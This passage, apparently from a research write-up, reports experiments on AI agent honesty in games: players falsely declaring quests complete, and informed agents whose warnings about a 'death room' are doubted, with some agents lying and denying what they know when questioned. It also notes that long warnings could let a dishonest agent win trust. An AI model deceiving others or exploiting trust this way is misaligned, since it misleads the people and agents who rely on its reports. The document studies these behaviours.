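| Games that reached any verdict | 43 of 59 | 10 of 58 |
| Games in which the player tried to name the site and token | 4 of 59 | 42 of 58 |

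Part of the drop came from players giving fewer verdicts, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. If each verdict still had the original 42% chance of being false, there would be less than a 1% chance that none of the ten were false. However, the ten games that reached a verdict may not have been typical. None of the players in either group won.

The sentence gave the player a way to check its own claim. Without it, "complete" was a guess about what the game required, and a trainer who punished those guesses as lies might only have taught the model to stop declaring anything. The choice of permitted answers seemed to matter too. In an earlier version without the option "not yet decidable", players declared the quest complete or unreachable in 38 of 40 games. After Bronder added it, they did so in 7 of 40 on the same maps. These results come from one player model in one game, so the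 size of the effects may not carry over to other systems.

### Honest warnings that listeners doubt

An honest model may still do little good for listeners who cannot check its claims. When Casey and colleagues tested eight leading models in their game, the informed agent was honest in 79 of 392 runs. Those 79 runs included 237 uninformed agents, and about half of them openly doubted the warning or asked for a justification. Of the agents who did so, 44% entered the death room, compared with 21% of the others.

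Doubt may not have caused the whole difference, because some models could be both more suspicious and worse at the game. But a gap also appeared within a single model. Claude Sonnet 5 agents entered the death room 75% of the time when they had voiced doubt and 10% of the time when they hadn't.

The listeners had some reason to be suspicious. They didn't know that anyone had inside information, and an agent that wanted a food room to itself would gain by scaring the others away from it. Casey and colleagues then told all the agents that one of them knew where the death room was, without identifying that agent. Before this change, at least one agent entered the death room in 88% of honest runs. Afterwards, this happened in 1 of 229.

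The announcement also made six of the eight models much less deceptive. It works like the record showing that an agent's tests finished, because listeners know that someone is holding information back and can ask for it. But being asked led some informed agents to lie instead of staying silent. The number of runs with false statements rose from one to 42, and in 39 of those the informed agent denied knowing anything.

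How the agent worded its warning may also matter. Honesty training made Qwen3.6-27B about as honest as adjusting its activations in an "honest" direction while it ran. But 37% of listeners doubted the trained version's short warnings, compared with 4% for the adjusted version's longer ones. If listeners trusted the longer warnings because of their length, a dishonest agent could gain the same trust by writing long warnings.
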